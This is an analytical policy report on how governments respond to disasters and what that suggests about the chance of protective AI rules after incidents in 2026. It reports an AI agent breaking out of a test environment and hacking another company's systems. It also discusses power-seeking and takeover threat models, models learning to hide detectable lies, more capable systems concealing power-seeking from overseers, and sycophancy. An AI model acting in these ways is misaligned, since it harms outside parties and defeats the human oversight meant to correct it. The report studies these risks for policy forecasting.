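The elections of November 3, 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

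That question combined two very different concerns. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people often oppose because they use so much electricity and water. Many of the 56 percent may have cared more about their electricity bills than about AI agents escaping from tests. In a more directly relevant September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Even that poll doesn't show how much the break-in changed people's opinions.

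On November 19, two Democrats and one Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs complained in the announcement that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors released a full discussion draft around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

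| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would examine the models | How the government would control release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Two Democrats and a Republican, House | Government staff working inside AI companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| MONITOR Act | A Democrat, Senate | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
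| FRONTIER Act, revised | A Democrat, House | Independent organisations | No binding safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

Hashim and colleagues, who write for the newsletter Transformer and favour strong rules, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to outsiders, such as a company whose systems a model breaks into. It would also let a government testing centre limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, and require people to keep overseeing AI research done by AI systems.

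Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly, but it is fairly short by historical standards. If the president signed the Act in July 2027, a year after the break-in, most of it would apply from January 2029. That would be 30 months after the break-in, compared with a median of 35 months between the famous disasters and the main rules that followed.

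Expecting Trump to sign an AI bill by July 2027 would be optimistic. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, assuming every member votes. In December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, and Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision of the bill they had written together.

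The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus among Democrats on what a final law should contain. Members had not decided whether federal rules should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

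More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, and they plan to use it to find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus can't order anyone to do anything, but its members would have the job of explaining an incident while people were still paying attention, as earthquake scientists did for earthquakes.

### How the response compares with earlier disasters

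In early December, nearly five months after Hugging Face's disclosure, Congress had not passed a law in response. This is weak evidence that it never will. Of the nine famous disasters whose lags were measured earlier, only the Christchurch shootings led to a statute within five months. Suppose a forecaster had thought in July that Congress was as likely as not to pass a protective law eventually. If eight of nine such laws take longer than five months, the wait alone should barely change the forecast:

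*(0.5 × 8/9) ÷ (0.5 × 8/9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%*

The even odds are only an illustration, and there was good reason to start lower, because the break-in killed nobody and near misses and accidents without deaths rarely lead to statutes by themselves. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading developers have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

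The lack of a published binding order or agency rule is more unusual. American regulators stopped licensing reactors after Three Mile Island, approved trading pauses 35 days after the Flash Crash, and suspended Cruise's permits within 22 days of an accident. In each case an official already had power over the companies. No federal agency has clear legal power to stop a developer from testing an AI agent or to set conditions for the tests. The administration showed in June that it could use export controls to take a model off the market, but these are designed to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to preventing accidents in a developer's own tests.

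### The Nvidia scandal and chip exports

Washington moved faster that autumn on exports of AI chips, which the Commerce Department already had the power to restrict. Megaspeed, a Singapore company and one of Nvidia's large customers, faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China.

Eighteen days after the first report, on November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it placed export restrictions on Megaspeed and six other companies. Members of both parties also tried to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, drawing on existing proposals, including the Chip Security Act of 2025. By the start of December, Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding restrictions.

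The scandal may not have caused the interim rule, since a rule on a technical loophole usually takes longer than 18 days to write. The scandal's effect on the defence bill is easier to see, because supporters gained momentum after Huang's return. Chip exports were also a politically easier subject than AI safety, because both parties were already worried about China and the restrictions would fall mainly on sales to foreigners. Bills to control AI developers' own tests had neither advantage, and they were not attached to an annual defence bill that could carry them through Congress.

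## How closely AI resembles the industries in the historical record

The record of older disasters helps predict how governments will respond to AI accidents only if AI resembles older industries in the ways that shape government responses. People who worry about an AI catastrophe disagree about whether it does, mostly in arguments about warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that could prompt action before a catastrophe. There is strong public support for regulating AI, but the United States has no dedicated federal AI regulator, and competition with a foreign rival makes politicians reluctant to slow AI down. The time between a small accident and a very large one may also be much shorter for AI than for older industries.

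### The case against relying on warning shots

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she argues that people learn from an event only if they already have an idea of what it would mean. She imagines an AI system that controls hospital equipment and decides to let several thousand intensive-care patients die. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have lost interest.

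Some of the older cases support her. The British government first blamed influenza for many of the deaths from the London smog. When workers died making the additive for leaded petrol, people worried more about factories than about lead in the air.

A comment on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern's reaction to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. He said that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation, so two people can see the same event and one may treat it as an easily patched bug. This fits the experiments in which people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen.

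In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, compared AI policy with pandemic policy (posted as So8res, 2022). In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run, and by October 2022 he thought the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, often depends on public money, and he thought only a handful of researchers wanted it. If governments would not ban it after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, he saw little hope that they would restrict AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it.

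COVID-19 is a weaker test than Soares suggests, because nobody has established that such research caused it. President Trump has since paused federal funding for some of this research, which makes the result look somewhat better, but the pause came more than five years after the pandemic began and is much less than a ban.

Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger thinks the effects of a warning shot are hard to predict and more likely to be bad than good. New rules might slow careful developers more than reckless ones. A frightened government might take over AI development and manage it worse. Countries might also invest more in AI after seeing how powerful it is, as the United States spent more on science after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik.

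Other sceptics doubt that a suitable event will happen. It would have to come early enough, and people would have to blame AI for it and turn against AI development itself. If someone designed a deadly virus with AI's help, investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and doctors would probably be using AI to fight the outbreak. After an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, a government might decide that it needed more AI to defend itself.

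### The case for expecting a response

The simplest reply to Soares is that COVID-19 is only one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented on Soares's post that this was the only good counterargument he had heard. A government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so he thought there might be a 10 percent chance of governments acting sensibly on AI.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post gave examples of governments doing better. Before any catastrophe, they prepared for the Year 2000 computer bug, set up a system to track asteroids, and secured Soviet nuclear weapons through the American Nunn-Lugar programme. But they mostly had to spend money, and did not have to restrict a profitable industry. Bensinger replied that controlling advanced AI is harder than anything governments have achieved before, so matching their best past performance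 would not be enough.

Other optimists expect governments to treat AI differently because it threatens politicians themselves. A politician could ignore unsafe medicines or oil tankers without much personal danger. If politicians believe that AI could kill everyone, including them, they may treat it like a hostile state and act before any disaster. Some industry leaders have given them reason to worry. The Associated Press reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

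This argument gives more reason to expect urgency than restraint. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, then built tens of thousands of warheads. The argument also holds only if leaders believe in the danger, which Trump has called a hoax.

A warning shot could also change how AI companies behave, even if governments do nothing. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, replied to So8res that this was the main effect they hoped for. By autumn 2026 the leaders of several companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is some evidence for Hubinger and Shah's view, although the growing power of the companies' models may have influenced these leaders more than any incident did.

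Two estimates from the same discussion show where people disagree. The forecaster Eli Lifland thought there was a 75 percent chance of at least one warning shot, a 50 percent chance that people concerned about AI would have a good plan for it, a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to carry the plan out, and a 5 percent chance that the plan would then turn a disastrous future into a good one:

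*0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.7%*

The first three steps alone give about 13 percent, so most of Lifland's pessimism came from how hard he thought the underlying problem was rather than from doubts about whether anyone would respond. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10 percent, but thought one would probably lead to much more work on safety, mainly inside AI companies. Neither estimate used data on past disasters.

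### Comparing the features that matter

The table compares AI in late 2026 with drugs, aviation, nuclear power and finance around the time of their best-known disasters. The last column shows how each difference changes the chance of a protective response in the United States. The last row is an exception, and concerns whether the response would come in time.

| Feature | The four older industries | AI in late 2026 | Effect |
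|---|---|---|---|
| Visible cause | Usually clear for drugs and aircraft, less so in finance | The company may be clear, but the reason for a system's behaviour often isn't | Lowers |
| Agreed remedy | Often a bill or proposal already pending | Several bills with a similar structure | Raises |
| Existing regulator | Yes, though some were weak | None with clear power over AI development | Lowers strongly |
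| Organised opposition | Mostly from companies | From the president, and partly from companies | Unclear |
| Foreign competition | Rarely a main argument | Central to the debate | Lowers |
| Public opinion | Divided on nuclear power | About two-thirds want more regulation | Raises slightly |
| Time between small and large accidents | Often years | Unknown, possibly months | Makes a late response more likely |

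These judgements come from case studies, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for having a regulator and a ready proposal, which were present in most of the fast responses.

### Causes and remedies

After an air crash, investigators can often trace the accident to a part or a decision. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that AI developers can't do the same. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong inside it. The supplement's example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases involving psychosis and suicide.

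However, a government may not need a full explanation to act. The SEC acted without one after the Flash Crash. It matters more that people can see who was responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, the public found out who it was because OpenAI came forward. The source would be harder to identify if the developer stayed silent or a criminal used a model that anyone can download.

According to Saxena, 11 AI bills in Congress had cleared committee by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. The three leading bills on advanced models have a similar structure, so their supporters agree on more than the sponsors of the oil spill bills did in the 1970s.

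A bill that is ready when an accident happens may still not fit it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The American drug law that followed thalidomide was similarly mismatched to that disaster.

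### Regulators and opponents

The lack of a federal regulator probably lowers the chance of a quick response more than anything else. States can fill part of the gap. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150. These ranged from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, so few would control the development of advanced models. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and many of their candidates had promised action on technology.

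China may be better prepared for an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a national system that China has used for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks since the early 2000s. The system divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and a Chinese standards committee has adopted a similar framework for AI. Having this framework in place could save officials time deciding who is in charge, but it isn't evidence that they would restrict a leading Chinese developer after an accident.

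Opposition from AI companies is harder to judge. Many of their leaders now say governments should help supervise AI, but the Associated Press notes that it is unclear how much oversight they would accept. Industry support helped with the trading pauses and the limits on CFCs. But companies often welcome regulation in general and fight the provisions that would burden them most, as trading firms did with those on source code.

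The most powerful opponent of strict AI rules in 2026 was President Trump, who, according to the Associated Press, sees AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. A president can veto a bill but leaves office after a fixed term, whereas industries have often opposed rules for decades.

### Foreign competition and public opinion

Foreign competition was a smaller obstacle to regulating older industries because governments could apply their rules to foreign companies too. A foreign drug maker needs the FDA's approval to sell medicines in the United States, and foreign tankers that visit American ports must have double hulls. The United States can also restrict Chinese AI products in its own market, but this would not stop China from using AI for military or scientific advantage.

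Voters have mixed feelings about competing with China on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which most Americans said the United States must develop AI faster than China but also wanted to slow AI down. In an Associated Press and NORC poll that month, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half gave that rating to competing with China. People may agree with a statement about beating China but care more about safety.

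Public support for regulating AI is broad and may be growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent, including 61 percent of Republicans, wanted more regulation. The overall figure was up six points since December 2025. In another survey, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

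Gun control shows that broad public support may not produce a law. About nine in ten Americans supported wider background checks after Sandy Hook, and the proposal still failed in the Senate. AI regulation has one advantage over gun control, because the public does not yet clearly trust one party more on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. But 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with only 54 percent of Republicans. If that gap widens, the gun studies will become a better guide to how governments will respond to AI.

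### International agreement after disasters

Most of this evidence concerns governments regulating companies in their own countries. An international agreement requires rival governments to accept the same limits, and disasters have seldom persuaded them to do so quickly.

The two treaties adopted within five months of Chernobyl are the most encouraging case. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it could not hide the accident because radioactive fallout reached Sweden within two days. But the treaties covered only reporting accidents and helping after them. Countries did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

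Agreements on disease have also focused on reporting and cooperation. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments took two years to strengthen the international rules on reporting outbreaks. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared. The United States did not take part, and governments postponed the rules on sharing virus samples.

Limits on a technology itself are harder to agree on. In the comments on So8res's post, Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had found that things were easy to ban when nobody really wanted them. Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war, and CFCs had substitutes. Governments and companies, by contrast, want AI very much.

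Nuclear weapons partly contradict Sandberg's rule, because many countries had reasons to want them but few acquired them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop the weapons from spreading and had enough power over smaller countries to do so, but they kept their own. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep the most powerful AI away from other countries without limiting themselves.

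AI may also be harder to control than nuclear weapons. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky accepts that governments might control advanced chips, much as they control uranium, if only a few companies can make them. But better software can get more out of the same chips, and AI can earn money for its owners, unlike an atomic bomb. If an AI accident did serious harm in several countries, governments might therefore agree quickly to report future accidents but would be much less likely to agree on a binding limit on how powerful AI systems can become.

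### Whether there will be time to act

Perhaps the most important difference is that AI may not give people the chance to learn from accidents. They can learn only if they survive the first serious accident and have time to act before the next. Older industries usually met both conditions. Even after Chernobyl, governments could investigate and change the rules.

People who fear an AI catastrophe think an advanced system that escaped human control might not leave governments a chance to regulate afterward. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. If it is possible, the strong government responses to very large disasters in other industries are little reassurance, and safety depends on how governments respond to smaller accidents, where their record is worse.

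Even a strong response to a small accident would have to come soon enough:

*time until the rule is in force < time until the larger accident*

The main rule came a median of 35 months after the famous disasters. Developers replace their leading models within months, so the next accident may involve a much more capable system than the one investigators are studying. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are also harder to oversee.

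The incidents of 2026 are a reason for some hope. Several happened within months of each other, and none was catastrophic, so governments may get many warnings before a disaster. But people can get used to frequent minor accidents, and a weak system's failures may not reveal how a stronger one would fail.

A short gap between accidents also makes the lack of a regulator more harmful. A regulator that already has power over a company can act within weeks, as California's did with Cruise. A government that first has to pass a law and create an agency could easily be too late if the next accident comes within a year or two.

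## Turning the historical record into estimates for AI

The historical record can give a rough estimate of the chance that a protective rule will be in force a given time after an AI accident. The estimate is about 6 percent after one year, using illustrative inputs that allow for the bias in lists of famous disasters. Forecasts of AI risk tend not to state this figure, even when they depend heavily on how well people correct their mistakes after AI does visible harm.

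### What forecasts of AI risk assume

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
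3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against people's wishes but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power (40 percent).
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

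Carlsmith makes assumptions about correction at the fourth and fifth steps. He expects a good number of warning shots before AI does $1 trillion of damage, so the fourth step can happen only if people respond to them inadequately. At the fifth step, he gives a 60 percent chance that the damage stops short of permanent disempowerment. Neither step's estimate is a forecast of regulation, because companies could also withdraw a product or find a technical solution.

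The result depends heavily on these two steps. Someone who trusted people to correct the problem might lower the two estimates to 45 and 20 percent, which would bring the total below 2 percent. Someone who did not might raise them to 85 and 60 percent, for a total of about 10 percent.

Carlsmith thinks it is overoptimistic to rely on warning shots. A developer that penalises a model for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. Even if everyone recognised the danger, some developers might continue for profit or for fear of falling behind. But he thinks a frightening enough failure could lead to worldwide bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. He notes that accidents contributed to a decline in the use of nuclear power.

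Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, is more comfortable with governments waiting for harm before they act. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He holds this view even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. Democracies do normally work this way, but that is reassuring only if they react fast enough.

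The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. By the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. One of four main sources of disagreement was how adequately society would respond. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention that policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Attention after earlier disasters often failed to produce a rule, which is a reason for caution about lowering estimates on this basis.

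In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) came closer to asking about government response. They asked seven skilled forecasters for the chance that two things would both happen by 2050: AI would kill more than a million people within a year without anyone intending it, and the world's response over the next two years would reduce the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10 percent. The average answer was 6 percent.

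This forecast gives the chance that a disaster happens *and* the response fails, so it doesn't show how likely the response is to fail once a disaster happens. If the forecasters gave the disaster a 10 percent chance, they expected the response to fail 60 percent of the time, but if they gave it a 30 percent chance, they expected failure only 20 percent of the time. The question also sets a low bar, since a response that cut the risk by 15 percent would count as a success.

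In the same study, five experts considered a warning shot in which AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. On average, they said this would nearly double their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts did not expect the event to frighten leaders into reducing the risk. They may have expected that and still raised their estimates, because their answers combine the effect of any such response with the evidence the event would give that AI was more dangerous than they had thought.

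### The chance that a rule is in force

The chance *P* that a protective rule is in force *t* months after an event is the product of four terms:

*P(t) = R × D × F(t) × S(t)*

- *R* is the chance that the event leads to any binding response, whether it tightens or loosens control.
- *D* is the share of those responses that are protective.
- *F(t)* is the share of protective responses in force by month *t*.
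- *S(t)* is the share of those that governments have not yet rolled back.

Multiplied together, *R* and *D* give the response rate in the sense used so far.

If a rule has the same chance of taking effect every month, and half of the rules are in force after *m* months, then:

*F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)*

Suppose that 30 percent of events lead to a binding response, 70 percent of the responses are protective, the median lag is 24 months, and governments roll nothing back. After 12 months, the chance is:

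*0.30 × 0.70 × (1 − 2^(−12/24)) × 1 ≈ 6%*

A response rate of 80 percent, taken from a list of famous disasters, would give an estimate of about 16 percent. Even that estimate is low, because most rules take more than a year to arrive.

The constant monthly chance is a simplification, but it fits the nine famous disasters fairly well. The median lag from disaster to main rule was 35 months, using only the American response in the case of thalidomide. With that median, the formula predicts that 21 percent of the rules would be in force after 12 months and 51 percent after 36. The actual shares were three of nine (33 percent) and five of nine (56 percent).

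However, the average combines three fast rules with slower ones. The fast rules were the two American drug laws, which legislators attached to pending bills, and New Zealand's gun ban. No other main rule took effect sooner than 30 months after the disaster. The first-year estimate should therefore be higher for a country with a bill close to passing, and lower for one where the sponsors still disagree about the basics.

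### Estimates with a range of inputs

The table repeats the calculation with less and more favourable inputs. The median lag for the famous disasters depends on which responses and rules count, so the table uses the highest and lowest medians, 53 and 18 months. The other inputs are judgements.

| Inputs | Any binding response | Share protective | Median lag | Share not rolled back | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
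|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 10% | 50% | 53 months | 90% | 0.7% | 1% | 2% |
| Illustrative | 30% | 70% | 24 months | 100% | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| Famous disasters, uncorrected | 80% | 70% | 24 months | 100% | 16% | 28% | 36% |
| Favourable | 60% | 90% | 18 months | 100% | 20% | 33% | 41% |

The first and last rows are extremes, since the inputs are unlikely to be all unfavourable or all favourable. Even with all favourable inputs, the chance is still below 50 percent after three years.

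The lag has the best support, at least for famous disasters, because the dates of laws and rules are public. The evidence on rollback is good enough for this purpose, because lowering the last term from 100 to 90 percent reduces the one-year estimate only from 6.2 to 5.5 percent.

The share of responses that are protective is much less certain. The best data on direction come from American gun laws, where the direction depended on which party controlled the legislature. A share of 50 percent would make sense if AI became as partisan as gun control, and 90 percent if both parties blamed the developer and wanted stricter rules.

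The chance of any binding response affects the estimate most, and it is also the input with the weakest evidence. Raising it from 10 to 60 percent, with the other illustrative inputs unchanged, raises the one-year estimate from 2 to 12 percent. The 30 percent figure is a guess, because nobody has counted the responses to every serious accident in a range of industries. Lowering the chance from 80 percent to 30 assumes that a disaster is about nine times as likely to become famous if it leads to a binding response.

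The right response rate also depends on how much harm the accident does. It should be much higher for an AI system that kills thousands of people than for a break-in that hurts nobody. These estimates therefore apply more to the warning shots before Carlsmith's fourth step than to what governments would do after $1 trillion of damage.

A rule can also be in force without preventing the next accident. The formula doesn't account for whether the rule works, so in each case the chance of useful protection is lower than the figure in the table.

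### Emergency orders under existing powers

A regulator that already has power over a company can avoid most of the lag, as California's did with Cruise and the SEC did after the Flash Crash. Carlsmith similarly notes in a footnote that a decision to recall a product can be quick.

Suppose such powers cut the median lag from 24 months to two, and the other illustrative inputs stay the same:

*0.30 × 0.70 × (1 − 2^(−12/2)) ≈ 21%*

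The chance of a response within one year more than triples, even assuming governments respond no more often than before. They would probably respond more often too, because an official can issue an order without a majority in the legislature.

But if half of these orders had expired without a replacement by the end of the year, the chance would fall to about 10 percent. An order is most useful if it limits the danger while someone writes a permanent rule.

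This is a reason to give a regulator emergency powers before an accident, as the SAFE AI Act would, even if the detailed standards have to wait.

### How far AI could advance during the lag

A lag of two years matters more if the technology changes quickly. One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *t* months it grows by a factor of:

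*2^(t/d)*

A quantity that doubles every four months doubles six times during a 24-month lag, growing by a factor of 64. Over an 18-month lag, it grows by a factor of about 23.

Four months is close to the latest doubling time from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023. Using only models released since 2024 gives 89 days, while METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days for models released since 2023.

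| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Growth over 24 months | Growth over 35 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 days | 10 times | 22 times | 88 times |
| 131 days | 18 times | 48 times | 280 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 64 times | 430 times |
| 89 days | 71 times | 300 times | 4,000 times |

The last column mainly shows how uncertain three-year forecasts are, because small differences in the doubling time compound and nobody knows whether the trend will continue. The measurements are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached.

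A model that can do tasks 64 times as long is not therefore 64 times as dangerous. But a rule that bans a particular failure may be out of date by the time it takes effect, while a duty to test every new model before release could still apply.

The lag can also be compared directly with the wait for a larger accident. Suppose that a larger accident will happen eventually, that it is equally likely in any month, and that its median wait is *n* months. If its timing is unrelated to that of the rule, the chance that the rule takes effect first is:

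*n ÷ (n + m)*

If the median wait for the accident is 12 months and the median lag is 24 months, this chance is one in three. Multiplying by the 21 percent chance of a protective response gives 7 percent. With emergency powers and a median lag of two months, the result is 18 percent.

### What repeated incidents add

Governments may get several chances to respond. If each incident independently had a 21 percent chance of eventually producing a protective rule, the chance that at least one of five would do so is:

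*1 − (1 − 0.21)^5 ≈ 69%*

But the incidents are not independent, because the same president, committee chair or Senate minority can block the response to each one. Imagine a 70 percent chance that someone in power will block every proposal, and a 30 percent chance that nobody will, in which case each incident has a 70 percent chance of producing a rule. The average for a single incident is still 21 percent, but the result for five is very different:

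*0.30 × (1 − 0.30^5) ≈ 30%*

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first two incidents. If neither produces a rule, the probability that someone is blocking every proposal is about 96 percent, and the chance that a third incident will succeed is only about 3 percent. However, it can take years to know that a response has failed, so a few quiet months after an incident are weak evidence of failure.

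Elections can remove an obstacle to regulation, so five incidents over six years give governments more separate chances to act than five in one summer. The cluster of AI incidents in 2026 happened under one president and one Congress, so it should count as closer to one trial than to several. The new Congress in January 2027 will begin a partly new trial.

Repeated accidents can also make governments more likely to respond each time. A bill that fails after one accident may already be drafted when the next one happens, as with the oil spills of the 1970s and 1980s, and a second accident makes it harder for a company to call the first a freak event. But the public may pay less attention over time, though the evidence from hurricanes after COVID-19 is too weak to show how quickly.

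Carlsmith adds that more capable AI systems may misbehave openly less often without being any safer, because they will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people will detect and correct. Incidents might therefore stop while the danger remains, and legislators could easily take their absence as a sign that they no longer need to act.
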